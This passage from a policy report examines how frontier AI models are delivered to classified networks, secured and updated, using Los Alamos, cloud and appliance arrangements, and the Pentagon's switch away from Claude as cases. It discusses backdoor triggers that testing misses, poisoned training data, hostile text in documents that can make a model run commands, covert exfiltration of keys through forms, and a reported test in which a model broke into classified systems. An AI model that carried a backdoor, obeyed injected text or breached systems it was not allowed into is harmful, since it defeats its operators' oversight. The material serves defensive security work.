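| Encryption of stored weights and documents | Read them directly | AES-256, already in wide use |
| Hashes used as measurements | Pass off altered software as approved | SHA-384 or SHA-512; SHA3 inside hardware |

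Signatures and key exchange are the most exposed to quantum attack because most systems still use older methods for them, such as RSA and elliptic curves, which a sufficiently large quantum computer could break. Stored weights encrypted with AES-256 are safer, since the best known general quantum attack would still need about 2¹²⁸ steps, which is far out of reach. But a thief who copies the encrypted file and records the exchange that delivered its key could decrypt the weights later by breaking that exchange. An air-gapped site can avoid this risk by having couriers carry the key by hand.

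Breaking a signature method does not expose anything recorded in the past, but it lets an attacker forge attestations and firmware from that day on. A site may not be able to wait and change methods shortly beforehand, because the necessary keys and checks may be fixed in the chip. The NSA warned that these parts "may be difficult to update throughout a device's operational lifetime" (quoted in The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research*, 2026), and that buyers who neglect them may later have to replace the hardware.

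Anthropic's result does not affect LMS and XMSS, two replacements for firmware signatures, because they rely on hash functions rather than the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Each of their one-time keys must sign only once. This limit is manageable for a manufacturer that issues a few firmware versions a year, but awkward for a chip that signs attestations constantly. Attestation will therefore probably depend on ML-DSA, despite the slightly lower confidence in it.

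The NSA also wants systems to have enough memory and processing power for future changes of cryptographic method. An ML-DSA-87 signature takes up 4,627 bytes, compared with 96 for a common elliptic-curve signature, so a small security circuit designed for the older kind may not have room for the new one.

From 1 January 2027, new purchases for national security systems must use quantum-resistant methods, and Otto reports that an executive order has moved the deadline for the whole federal transition from 2035 to 2030. An agency ordering accelerators for a secret network should therefore find out which signature methods are built into them. The NSA advises owners to isolate and monitor systems they cannot fix at once, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. An enclave on an air-gapped network is already isolated, so a forger would first have to reach it through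 an insider, a delivery or a compromised machine inside.

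## Moving a model into a closed network and keeping it up to date

The enclave runs only software that the lab and the agency have approved, and its machines cannot download new versions. So every model, and every correction to one, has to come in by a controlled route. The table shows one that combines ordinary software release practice with the controls in the draft by Thiergart and colleagues.

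| Stage | What happens | Failure it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze | The lab fixes one version of every part and stops changing it | The site runs a combination that nobody has tested |
| Pack | The lab puts weights, serving code and classifiers into one delivery | A part is missing and nobody inside can download it |
| Sign | The lab signs a list of the files and their hashes | Somebody later alters or swaps a file |
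| Transfer | Couriers or a one-way device bring the delivery in | A thief takes the weights on the way, or data leaves by the same route |
| Quarantine and scan | Staff examine the delivery on separate machines | Malicious code reaches the network |
| Check | The site verifies the signature and hashes again inside | A courier or a scanning machine has changed a file |
| Acceptance tests | The site tries the model on its own hardware and tasks | A genuine release works badly there |
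| Staged release | A few users get the new version first | A fault that the testers missed affects everybody at once |
| Rollback | The site keeps the previous version ready | A bad release leaves users without a model |
| Destruction | The site destroys older copies | A thief finds a copy that nobody is guarding |

### What the lab sends, and what its signature proves

A release includes the model's weights, serving code and classifiers. The serving code loads the weights, passes prompts to the model and returns its answers. The classifiers, which are usually smaller models, screen prompts and answers for misuse. These parts have to match. A classifier that the lab adjusted to one version's answers may miss more misuse in the next version's, so installing new weights with an old classifier could weaken a safeguard without causing a visible error.

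Ordinary installers also fetch missing pieces from the internet without anybody noticing. The lab can find out what its package lacks by first installing it on a machine with no network connection.

The lab lists every file in the release with its version and hash, then signs the list with a private key that only the lab holds. The agency checks the signature with the matching public key. It has to obtain that key only once, preferably in person, whereas relying on hashes alone would require a trustworthy copy of them for each release. The public key must not arrive on the same drive as the model, because someone who replaced one could replace the other.

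As with signed code, a valid signature proves only that somebody with the lab's private key signed these files and that nobody has changed them since. The model may have had a backdoor (hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off) when the lab signed it. A thief who stole the private key could also sign an altered model, and that signature would be valid.

An old release with a known flaw still has a valid signature, so an attacker could deliver it as if it were new. The site should refuse any version older than the one it already has unless two people authorize the downgrade.

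A signature check can also fail after a legitimate change to the weights. If the agency rounds the weights more coarsely to fit them onto older chips, the hash changes and the lab's signature no longer matches. The lab can avoid this by rounding the weights itself before it signs them.

Testing is a poor substitute for knowing where a model came from. If one ordinary prompt in ten million contains the trigger for a backdoor, a test with 100,000 such prompts has only about a 1 per cent chance of activating it. Even then, the testers would have to notice that the answer was wrong.

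### Getting the files in, and what screening can miss

At a site with a true air gap, everything comes in on drives. The rules of Thiergart and colleagues require two people to approve operations on the weights, and at least one must be a custodian from the highest vetting tier. On a government network, the lab and the agency could each supply one of the two approvers. The drives normally stay at the site, since security rules generally treat a drive as secret once someone connects it to a secret system.

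A site on an existing secret network could use a cross-domain solution instead. Some include a data diode, hardware that lets data travel in only one direction. At one gigabit per second, a terabyte would take a little over two hours to transfer. Inspecting the weights is much harder, because a cross-domain device can check that a document is in the expected format but not that a trillion numbers are the right ones. The device therefore adds little to the signature check for weights, although it is a quick way to transfer small files.

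Scanning also conflicts with the lab's wish to keep the weights encrypted until they reach the accelerators, because a scanner can't inspect encrypted weights. The two sides can largely resolve this by encrypting only the weights and delivering the code in readable form. They should also agree on a file format that can hold only numbers and labels, because some older formats, such as Python's pickle, can contain commands that run when a machine opens the file.

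Documents and datasets need a different kind of screening. In the SL5 draft's staging area, automated tools examine everything a model might read, including prompts, code, configuration files, images and sound, and quarantine anything suspicious. The detailed rule on human review covers only what the tools have flagged or could not process, and lets reviewers check just a sample of that, although the draft's overview implies that people review all of the data. Harmful text that the tools miss would probably enter the network without anybody having read it.

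Thiergart and colleagues call detecting such adversarial content "an open research problem" and consider the best available defences insufficient against sophisticated attackers. They also warn that attackers may write malicious files to deceive an AI code reviewer, so adding a second model as an inspector may not help much.

Their remedy is to isolate the data, pay for research, and record which version of the detector examined each item, so that staff can examine it again when the tools improve. This works for a document library, where staff can remove a bad document years later, but not for a finished model, because poisoned training text has already changed the weights. The lab would have to repair or retrain the model and deliver it again, so the agency depends on how well the lab screened the data before training.

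### How OpenAI's o3 reached Los Alamos

Los Alamos in New Mexico, one of the three US nuclear weapons laboratories, received a frontier model in 2025. In January of that year, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced a partnership with OpenAI to install the company's reasoning models on its Venado supercomputer and move the machine to a classified network. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025), the company would work with Microsoft and supply "o1 or another o-series model". The laboratory ultimately received o3, which was newer than o1.

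Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* reports that an OpenAI representative arrived at the laboratory in May with an armed escort and locked metal briefcases that held o3's weights. The magazine's reporter did not see the delivery, because he first visited the following January. The announcements by the laboratory and OpenAI do not mention the briefcases. Guards and locks protect the weights against theft in transit, but none of these accounts covers later steps, such as how staff checked the files on arrival or how they would replace the model.

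Venado has 2,560 Nvidia superchips, each combining an ordinary processor with an AI accelerator. According to Vox, researchers first used o3 on it for a wide range of science, and the machine moved to a secure network in August for weapons research. On 28 August, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) said the move had happened "earlier this year" and confirmed that o3 was running. Scientists from the two other weapons laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, share the machine. The new research on it includes studying how plutonium ages.

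Los Alamos moved the computer onto the closed network after the model was installed. This probably made installation easier, because engineers could find and fix faults before any weapons data reached the machine. But the move cut off a number of research projects, which Vox gives as one big reason for the laboratory's plan to open two more supercomputers in the summer of 2026. The method also works only once per machine, so any successor to o3 on Venado has to be installed on a system that already holds secrets.

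### Testing, switching over and destroying old copies

Once the model is inside the network, the site should first confirm that it has installed it correctly. The lab can send test prompts, the random seeds it used, and the answers its own machines gave. The site then runs the prompts with the same seeds and compares its answers with the lab's. Rounding will change a few tokens even if the installation is perfect, so the lab and the site have to agree beforehand how many differences are acceptable.

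The agency's own tests can use secret questions the lab has never seen, so the answers cannot have been in the training data. However, a small test can miss a small decline. With 400 questions, a score of 90 per cent is uncertain by about three points either way, so the new version could be two points worse than the old one without anybody noticing. With 4,000 questions, the uncertainty falls to about one point, but somebody with a clearance has to write and mark them. The testers should also try prompts the model ought to refuse, because the classifiers may behave differently on the agency's hardware.

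Even good tests miss rare faults, so the site gives the new version to a few people first. If ten analysts each ask 40 questions a day for a working week, they receive 2,000 answers. A fault that affects one answer in 1,000 has an 86 per cent chance of appearing at least once. A fault that affects one in 100,000 has only a 2 per cent chance, but it would appear about ten times a day in a public service that gives a million answers a day. Staff at a closed site therefore learn much more about rare faults from the public version's users than from their own.

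If the new version fails, users need the old one back quickly. Gary Grider, who runs high-performance computing at Los Alamos, told Vox he "was surprised how fast people became dependent" on the model. So the site has to keep the previous weights along with the matching code, classifiers and keys. Rolling back also restores any flaws the update had corrected, so it should be temporary and require authorization from two people.

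The site should destroy older copies once the new version has proved reliable. They may share most of their weights with the current model, and staff tend to stop monitoring systems that nobody uses. Solid-state drives move data around internally and may keep fragments of deleted files, so deleting the weights is not enough. If the site has only ever stored the weights encrypted, it can destroy every copy of the key and then shred the drives. The SL5 draft sets no rules of its own for rollback or for disposing of old weights.

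The lab can count the shredded drives against the number it delivered, and the security module that held the key can issue a signed record of its deletion. Neither step rules out an unencrypted copy made earlier, so the lab can be no more confident that its old model is gone than it is that the model was protected while running.

### Weights that become secret

The lab cannot take back a model that an agency has trained further on classified reports. In the United States, a document that restates classified information in new words is itself classified, and nobody can reliably list which parts of the reports the model could restate. A prudent official will therefore treat the whole weights file as classified.

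Sending the lab only the difference between the new weights and the old ones does not avoid this, because the secret reports produced that difference. The agency keeps a better model, while the lab's public model and its other customers gain nothing from it.

An agency that trains a model on its own reports also has to repeat the training inside the network at each update, because changes calculated for the old weights generally will not work on new ones. This requires the original reports, training hardware and people who can use it, and the extra work delays every release. If the agency instead keeps its reports in a searchable library, it can connect the same library to the new model on the first day.

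The boundary is less obvious when the training text is not secret. An agency might train a model on public articles about one obscure harbour because it is planning an operation there. The selection of articles reveals the plan, and anyone who noticed that the model was unusually accurate about that harbour might guess it. Conversely, cleared staff could write fictional reports in the style of secret ones, with no real facts in them. If a reviewer approved these for release, the lab could train its ordinary model on them. This is probably the best way to get an improvement back to the lab, though it takes skilled people to write realistic reports that reveal nothing secret.

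Agencies that cannot share their data with one another face a similar problem, and the three nuclear weapons laboratories have tested a partial solution. Sandia Lab News' *Three national security laboratories, one AI model* describes a prototype called Chandler, which the laboratories trained together while each kept its data on its own computers. The technique is federated learning. Each laboratory starts with the same weights *w* and trains them for one phase (an epoch) on its own data. Software then averages the three results:

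new *w* = (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + *w*₃) ÷ 3

Suppose one weight starts at 0.50, and training at the three laboratories changes it to 0.53, 0.49 and 0.54. The laboratories exchange these weights, but not their documents, and all three start the next epoch from the average, 0.52.

The prototype is good evidence that the method can work across three separate institutions and computer systems, but much weaker evidence that it keeps their data secret. Each laboratory's weights contain traces of its documents, and whoever does the averaging sees all three sets of weights. The final model may have memorised material from every laboratory, and Sandia Lab News reports that researchers are still working on ways to prevent this. Until they succeed, the averaged weights need at least as much protection as the most sensitive data used to train them, and only people allowed to see all three laboratories' data can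 safely use the model.

The laboratories seem to have recognised this, since they signed a memorandum covering data management and the transfer of weights. Si Hammond, a programme director at the National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees the laboratories, wants to train and repeatedly retrain models on classified data. This is the project's purpose, but the article does not say that the prototype's data were classified.

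Federated training also fits the SL5 rule against direct links between enclaves better than ordinary distributed training does. If the sites exchange weights only once per epoch, couriers could carry them on encrypted drives. But the sites' versions of the model drift apart while each site trains alone, so averaging them may give a worse model than training on all the data together.

### How far the secret version lags behind

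OpenAI released o3 to the public in April 2025, and Los Alamos announced on 28 August that the model was running on its classified network, a lag of at most about four and a half months. The weights arrived within about six weeks of the public release, so most of the delay came after delivery. This is a single case on a newly converted machine, so it may not be typical, and the lag on commercial clouds for secret data could be quite different.

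A model also keeps aging after the site installs it, which adds to the delay users experience. If the model is *V* months old at installation and the site replaces it every *R* months, its age in use runs from *V* to *V* + *R* months. With the Los Alamos lag and a new model every six months, users would have a model between four and a half and ten and a half months old. With one month of vetting and quarterly deliveries, the range would be one to four months. Delivering more often can help as much as vetting faster, but each delivery gives an attacker another chance to smuggle something in.

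Some delay in bringing in new weights is useful. In a public model's first weeks, millions of people use it, researchers and hobbyists try to break it, and the lab corrects much of what they find. An agency that waits two months gets these corrections in a single delivery, so I would not call a lag of two or three months a failure of the pipeline.

Security fixes cannot wait that long. Once a company publishes a fix, attackers can compare the old and new code to find the flaw. A closed network is harder to reach, but an attack can still come through an insider or a hostile document, and AI has made flaws quicker to find. In June 2026 Senator Mark Warner told a committee hearing that Anthropic's Mythos model "broke into almost all of our classified systems, not in weeks but in hours", according to Blaze News' *Too hot to handle* (2026). He attributed this to the head of the NSA. An unnamed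 official told the Associated Press that the model identified weaknesses in sensitive government systems during a test. It is unclear from either statement what access the model had at the start. Even the official's milder account is a strong reason not to leave known flaws unfixed for months.

A site can have a slow route for weights and a fast one for urgent corrections. Attackers would prefer the fast one, so the site should limit it to signed notices that take permissions away, for example by switching off a tool, blocking a file type or withdrawing a key. These notices need little testing because the worst they can do is interrupt the service. New code would still go through scanning and tests, but at the front of the queue.

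Suppose the lab discovers on a Monday that a sentence hidden in a document can make the model run a command. The lab fixes its public service that night. The closed site receives a notice and switches off the model's ability to run commands the same day. The fixed software arrives by courier on Wednesday and passes its tests on Friday, so analysts lose one feature for most of a week. Without the notice, the site would have to choose between running a model with a known flaw and shutting it down. A fault in the weights could take far longer to fix, and the site might have to use the previous version until then.

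### What may come back out

The lab needs to know about faults to correct them, but most records of a fault on a secret network are also secret. The table is a reasonable starting point for deciding what information may leave the network.

| Record | May it leave? |
|---|---|
| Prompts, answers and logs that quote them | No, if their content is classified |
| Crash dump (a copy of memory at the moment of failure) | No; it may contain both prompts and weights |
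| Version numbers and hardware error codes | Usually, after review |
| Usage figures | As rounded totals, some time later |
| Safety findings | After cleared staff have removed the secret details |
| Hostile text found in an incoming document | Only if a reviewer clears the text and its source |

Usage figures could reveal that an operation is under way, for example through a sudden rise in questions at three in the morning. Monthly totals avoid most of this risk. Hostile text is harder to share. Thiergart and colleagues want organisations to keep samples and pass signs of an attack to the people who build detectors. On a secret network, the sample may come from an intercepted message, and sharing it could reveal the interception.

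Cleared staff can often report a safety problem outside the closed network by recreating it without secret material. If a model miscounts ships when it reads three overlapping secret reports, they can write three imaginary reports that overlap in the same way and try them on an unclassified copy of the model. If the copy makes the same mistake, they can send the AI lab the complete example. Otherwise, someone from the lab has to come in to examine the problem. OpenAI's agreement with the national laboratories provides for company researchers with security clearances to review proposed uses and advise on safety. These researchers can share a general lesson with their colleagues, but only after a reviewer agrees that it is not secret.

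The agency and the lab should both have to review and approve every release from the network. An agency official trained in classification can recognise a secret in a report but not necessarily a fragment of the lab's weights, and the lab's representative has the opposite problem. Both will do better with a one-page form than with a million-line log.

Even a short form can carry hidden data if software fills it in. Fifty four-digit numbers can hold about 83 bytes, enough for two 32-byte encryption keys, and no reviewer could tell the altered numbers from genuine ones. The software that fills in the form should therefore run on a machine that has no access to the keys.

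## Arrangements governments have used so far

Los Alamos runs o3 on a government-owned computer, but the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies have mostly obtained frontier models through cloud companies and contractors. The arrangements differ in who can copy the weights, read the prompts and replace the model.

### Four ways to host a model

A classified region is a group of data centres that a cloud company runs only for classified work, with cleared staff and separate infrastructure. A contractor can run its own platform in such a region and connect it to a model there. Analysts then use the contractor's software and may never deal with the cloud company. A government-owned machine is a computer that an agency buys and runs, either directly or through the organisation that manages its laboratory. An air-gapped appliance is a set of servers and software that a vendor sells as a unit.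 It runs on the customer's premises without contacting the vendor.

| Arrangement | Who holds the weights | Who operates the machines | Who can read prompts | Who can push updates | Documented case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classified region | The cloud company | The cloud company | The agency, and the cloud company's administrators unless encryption stops them | The cloud company, with the agency's approval | GPT-4 on Microsoft's top-secret cloud |
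| Contractor's platform in a classified region | Usually the cloud company | The cloud company runs the servers and the contractor runs the platform | The same people, plus the contractor's administrators | The cloud company installs models and the contractor connects them | Claude through Palantir and Amazon |
| Government-owned machine | The agency or its laboratory | Their own staff | Their own administrators | Their own staff, using files from the lab | o3 at Los Alamos |
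| Air-gapped appliance | Whoever runs the appliance, perhaps only in encrypted form | The customer, a contractor or the vendor | The operator's administrators unless encryption stops them | The operator, using files from the vendor | Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud |

The table shows what people can technically do, whatever their contracts allow. It describes the usual division of work, which may differ at particular sites.

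Who holds the administrator accounts matters more than who owns the building. A cloud company's region on government land can still be a classified region, because the company's staff control the servers. A vendor-run appliance works much like a small private region. If the customer's staff run the same appliance, they have physical access to it, which is what today's protected chips are worst at resisting.

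### Microsoft, Amazon and Palantir

Amazon opened a cloud region for top-secret data in 2014, for the US intelligence agencies, and one for secret data in 2017. Microsoft also has regions at both levels. In May 2024 it disclosed that it had put OpenAI's GPT-4 on a top-secret cloud with no internet connection. Microsoft already ran OpenAI's models in its commercial cloud, so this did not give the weights to a new company.

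Anthropic reached classified users through Palantir, which sells software for organising and analysing data, and Amazon, whose cloud hosted Palantir's platform at IL6. US intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude through Palantir since November 2024, according to a federal judge's March 2026 order, the *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security users that can analyse top secret documents.

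By September 2025, Claude was in some cases the only top-tier model cleared for top-secret work, according to two officials cited in Albergotti (2025), *Anthropic irks White House with limits on models' use*. They said it was available through Amazon's GovCloud, but GovCloud is for unclassified data, so the top-secret work must have run in another region.

Valinsky (2026), in *Pentagon strikes deals with 7 Big Tech companies after shunning Anthropic*, says Claude was until recently the only AI model on the Pentagon's classified network. Anthropic made nearly the same claim in its legal complaint but qualified it with "reportedly". However, Microsoft announced in April 2025 that OpenAI's models were authorized on its government cloud at every classification level. Both accounts could be right, because authorization lets an agency use a service and does not mean the Pentagon had adopted it.

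The best public evidence of what a lab can still do after delivering a model comes from Anthropic's lawsuit over its exclusion from defence work. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) treats it as undisputed that Anthropic only supplies the model, either to the defence department or to a main contractor. Anthropic cannot see the prompts or "access, alter, or shut down" a deployed model. To change the model, it has to supply a complete replacement, which the cloud companies and the department test before approving it for operational use.

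Anthropic had made the same argument to an appeals court in April. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company denied having any "kill switch", and Newsday reports that it said it could not manipulate Claude on classified networks. As a party to the lawsuit, Anthropic had an interest in saying so. But the government had based much of its case on the claim that Anthropic might disable or alter the model during a military operation, and it later backed away from that claim. This makes the evidence about Anthropic's access unusually strong.

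A contractor's platform adds a company between the lab and its users without giving the lab any more control. When Claude runs on Palantir's platform, for example, an analyst who finds a fault may have to report it to Palantir, which then has to work out whether the cause is its own software, Amazon's servers or Claude.

### The laboratories and Google's appliance

At Los Alamos, the model runs on a government-owned machine, though a contractor manages the laboratory and employs its staff. OpenAI therefore depends on the laboratory's administrators to protect its model, as Anthropic depends on Amazon's. The laboratory's administrators have less experience than Amazon's in guarding other companies' software, but a great deal of experience in guarding nuclear secrets. This arrangement suits an organisation that already owns a supercomputer and has people to run it, but most agencies have neither.

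Google Distributed Cloud is an appliance that provides cloud services on a customer's own premises. The customer can choose who runs the air-gapped version. Google announced in April 2025 that it would offer its Gemini models on the product, and made them generally available on the air-gapped version that August.

When Google installs Gemini on a customer's premises, it puts the model's weights, one of its main trade secrets, on hardware that someone else may control. Nvidia, which supplies the chips, said in the April announcement that its confidential computing would keep customers' prompts private and let a model's owner protect it from unauthorized access and tampering. This is the only one of the four arrangements for which a supplier has publicly described a technical barrier between the operator and the weights.

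Like other chip protections sold today, the barrier would do little against an operator willing to open the server. A buyer would also need to know whether a particular government site had the feature switched on.

### The agreements of May 2026

On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon widened its choice of suppliers by naming SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. Breaking Defense reports that it added Oracle a few hours later. All eight companies are to "provide resources to deploy their capabilities" at IL6 and IL7, according to the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*.

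The eight agreements are with companies that do different things. OpenAI and Reflection develop models, as does SpaceX, which now includes xAI, the maker of Grok. Oracle mainly rents out computing, and Nvidia is best known for its chips. Google, Microsoft and Amazon run clouds and also develop models. The announcement does not identify whose machines OpenAI's model, for example, would run on. The agreements therefore do not all fit into one row of the table. Some could lead to a new model in an existing region, others to a new region or appliance.

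The Pentagon also now brings in new suppliers faster. Republic World's *Pentagon Reaches Agreements With Top AI Companies, But Not Anthropic* reports that newer AI companies say it takes less than three months to gain access to secret and top-secret systems, down from 18 months or longer. Anthropic went through 18 months of vetting before it was cleared to support classified projects, according to the court.

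The approval process may have become shorter without any loss of security, because a company that puts its model on an already authorized cloud inherits much of the cloud's compliance and officials have less to inspect. Officials may also now be accepting more risk. The companies' estimates don't show which steps became shorter, and a newly approved company is not well placed to judge whether its inspection was thorough.

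Using more suppliers also means there are more weights to guard. If five companies each install one model at both levels, there are ten copies, not counting backups. A thief who breaks into a shared cloud could reach several labs' models at once, unless each lab has its own enclave.

### GenAI.mil is large, but unclassified

GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's best-known AI service, runs on an unclassified network. It opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini and is meant for more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors. Vincent (2026) reports in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* that its models have cleared IL5, the highest level for unclassified data. An officer can use it to draft a sensitive but unclassified logistics plan, but cannot enter text from a secret report.

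OpenAI's ChatGPT and SpaceX's Grok joined GenAI.mil on 31 August 2026. OpenAI had expected ChatGPT to debut there in early July, according to Konkel and Kelley (2026), in *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says*. The delay of almost two months suggests that even an unclassified deployment of a familiar product can be delayed. ChatGPT went through months of security testing, according to Tucker (2026), in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*.

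In its first five months, more than 1.3 million people used the platform, roughly 40 per cent of its intended users. The War Department also counted "tens of millions of prompts". Even 100 million prompts would average about 77 per person, or three or four a week. That suggests many people tried the service a few times and a smaller number use it heavily, although the department has not published the distribution.

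The figures also allow a rough check on the earlier estimate that a million users, each receiving ten pages a day, would draw 30 gigabytes a day out of an enclave. If each of the 100 million prompts produced one page of text, the platform would have sent out about 2 gigabytes a day. A connection limited to that rate could still carry out a terabyte of weights, compressed sevenfold, in about ten weeks.

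Users' experience seems to depend heavily on the software around the model. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports one unnamed official's impression that 20 minutes with Claude at home could replace four hours on government systems. The official complained that GenAI.mil had no programming interface, could not work inside an email inbox and did not let the official build agents.

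The last complaint seems to conflict with the department's figures, which include hundreds of thousands of agents by May. The department may be counting simple assistants with saved instructions as agents, while the official probably meant programs that carry out long tasks across several systems. A frontier model is much less useful in a plain chat window than when it is connected to a person's files and tools, so installing the weights is only part of an agency's work.

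### Moving away from Claude

The Pentagon had to replace its main model for classified work at short notice because of a dispute with Anthropic over permitted uses. The episode is the best available test of how dependent an agency becomes on one supplier.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 27 February | Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth orders the department to stop using Anthropic within six months |
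| 5 March | The chief information officer gives the department's units 180 days to remove its products |
| 17 March | The chief AI officer expects to need more than a month just to start the transition |
| 1 May | The department announces the agreements with eight other companies |
| 10 September | Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, puts the transition at about 90 per cent |
| 5 October | The department tells the BBC that it has stopped using Anthropic's products |

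The department said it had finished the move, and confirmed this to MeriTalk (*DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*). The 180-day deadline was 1 September, so the move finished about five weeks late. The statement came a little over seven months after the order, and for nearly all of that time there was strong political pressure and a war with Iran.

It is less certain how far the transition had got in September. Michael told reporters that all work on Palantir's Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main platform for organising intelligence, had moved "months ago". But in a BBC report, reposted by MyJoyOnline as *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, several people said the department was still using Claude in the last days of September, including in operations against Iran. Several sources also described Claude as embedded in Maven.

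Michael had an interest in showing that the order had worked, and some of the BBC's sources were former officials or contractors who may not have seen every system. Both accounts could be partly true if Maven's main functions had moved while some units kept an older connection. Michael did not explain what the 90 per cent figure measured. If it counted systems, nine small ones out of ten could have moved while the tenth, which had most of the users, had not.

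Installing another model was apparently easier than removing Claude from Maven. A source close to Palantir told Scientific American in March that it was "simple to swap out the models and to install new ones." Lauren Kahn, a former defence official now at Georgetown University, told the BBC that removing Claude quickly would have been difficult because it was so deeply integrated into Maven. She said such tools were "not just plug and play".

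Suppose a platform uses Claude to list the vehicles in a set of drone reports, and another program turns the list into a one-page brief. A new model may find vehicles just as well but write "unknown" where Claude left a blank, and the other program may then count the unknowns as vehicles. Someone has to find this error, rewrite the instructions and test the whole sequence again on secret data. A platform with hundreds of such sequences would need months of this work even if every replacement model were better than the old one.

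The department also needed replacements that it had already approved for the same networks. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reports that officials were pursuing several models at once. Another obstacle was that some Pentagon staff and contractors considered Claude better than the alternatives and did not want to give it up, according to Republic World. Michael said in September that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" and found Grok much faster, but he gave no test results.

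Civilian agencies stopped much sooner than the Pentagon. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude at once, and the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models within about a week, according to the court. These agencies switched off a service, while the Pentagon had to keep its work going during the migration. An agency can usually leave a supplier in days if it is willing to go without the service, so the time it takes to restore the same work with another model is a better measure of dependence.

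Michael called the Pentagon's reliance on a single model a mistake, whatever one thought of Anthropic, because that model might also have fallen behind its rivals. He is right, but a second contract alone would not have solved the problem. A reserve model has to be on the same network, connected to the same documents and tested on the same tasks. The Pentagon could send it a small share of ordinary requests every week and compare the two models' answers, which would reveal most incompatibilities before an emergency. This would require more computing, more testing and protection for another set of weights.

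The department moved Maven's work from Claude to other models but kept using Maven, which is Palantir's platform. It may therefore depend less on any one lab now, but just as much on Palantir. If Palantir's software failed or its contract ended, analysts would lose access to their intelligence data, and the eight agreements with other companies would not immediately restore it.

### Britain, NATO and France

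Allied governments have to consider whether a foreign company, or the government it answers to, could cut off their access to a model, a concern that hardly arises in Washington. In September 2025, Britain's defence ministry signed a contract worth about £400 million with Google Cloud for a sovereign cloud, which keeps data under national control. That November, NATO's communications agency chose Google's air-gapped cloud for its analysis and training centre. A contract for such a cloud does not establish that a frontier model runs on it, or which version.

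NATO also bought a version of Maven in 2025. According to the BBC, some allies use the platform to share intelligence with the US government.

With an air-gapped appliance, a European customer can hold the machine and the encrypted weights and keep its prompts away from Google. It still depends on Google for new versions and, if the weights are sealed, for the keys. If the US government ordered Google to stop supplying a customer, an appliance with expiring keys would stop working when its keys expired, while one without them would keep running an ageing model. Key expiry protects Google from theft of the weights but is a serious risk for a foreign government, so the two sides would have to negotiate the expiry date before the purchase.

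France has chosen a domestic supplier. In January 2026 its armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement with Mistral, a Paris company, to run Mistral's models on infrastructure under French control. Mistral has published the weights of many of its models, and France can copy these freely, train them further and keep using them even if Mistral fails or an American firm buys it. France's control over the unpublished models depends on the terms of the agreement, though French courts could enforce those terms.

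France gives up some performance for this, because Mistral's models have generally scored below the best American ones. The difference may matter little for summarising reports but a lot for finding software flaws. Britain and NATO get access to stronger models but have less control over whether they will get future ones. A government that worries mainly about being cut off gains more from weights it may legally keep than from a data centre in its own country.

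### Can the operator copy the weights?

Public sources do not show whether the weights on the Pentagon's classified networks are protected from the people who run the machines. The best clue is Anthropic's evidence that it cannot shut down a deployed model. If Claude's weights had needed a key from Anthropic that expired every 90 days, the company could have shut the model down by not renewing the key, so the weights probably did not have this protection. Amazon could still have kept them encrypted with its own keys, which would protect them from the Pentagon but not from Amazon.

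The same evidence suggests that a lab would now struggle to negotiate an expiring key. The Pentagon justified its action against Anthropic partly by citing the risk that the company might disable the model during a military operation. An expiring key would create that risk, so military customers will presumably resist it unless somebody they trust can renew it. Splitting control with a neutral keyholder might satisfy both sides, but nobody has announced such an arrangement.

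In a classified region, the agency's staff normally reach the model only through the cloud company's service. This helps protect the lab's weights from its customer, but not from the cloud company's administrators, and some cloud companies develop competing models. On a government-owned machine, the customer's staff are the administrators. Accounts of the Los Alamos deployment do not cover whether o3's weights stayed encrypted after they left the briefcases.

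The department has said that it no longer uses Anthropic's products, but copies of Claude's weights could still be on its networks. It has not described how it or its contractors disposed of the old files and backups. Anthropic cannot check because it has no access to the networks.

Much else about these deployments is unknown, including which versions run at secret and top secret, how many people use them and how much they write. In May, Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026) said it was unclear how the department would use the new tools. Senator Warren's office raised the same matter in July in its *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026), including what the department tells Congress and the public. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, reports that by November the Pentagon had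 renamed its AI office the Super Intelligence Office and redesigned its website, and that experts were asking it to publish the kind of information the old office had supplied.

Some of this secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed description of an enclave's defences would help an attacker. But the department or a lab could disclose, without revealing how to defeat the protection, who holds the decryption keys and whether an outside examiner has tested it against a hostile administrator. Anthropic did something similar in 2025 when it announced limits on outgoing data without disclosing the actual limit.

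## Who sets and checks the limits on use

A lab and an agency can agree on what a model must not do, but on a closed network only the agency can see how people use it. Suppose they agree that nobody will use the model to track Americans, and an analyst then asks it to match 500 names against phone records. If the lab cannot see the request, it has to take the agency's word that the names are foreign. If the lab can see and block the request, then a company can interrupt an operation that elected officials have approved, perhaps because its software misclassified the names.

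A supplier's question about how its model is used can look like interference to a government customer. When the Pentagon excluded Anthropic, Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Michael took the question as a sign that Anthropic might disable its own software. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which quotes the appeals court's opinion, adds that Anthropic suggested the episode was a misunderstanding. Press reports in the court record connected the episode with the January 2026 operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

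### Four means of control

| Means | What it needs from the network | Behind an air gap |
|---|---|---|
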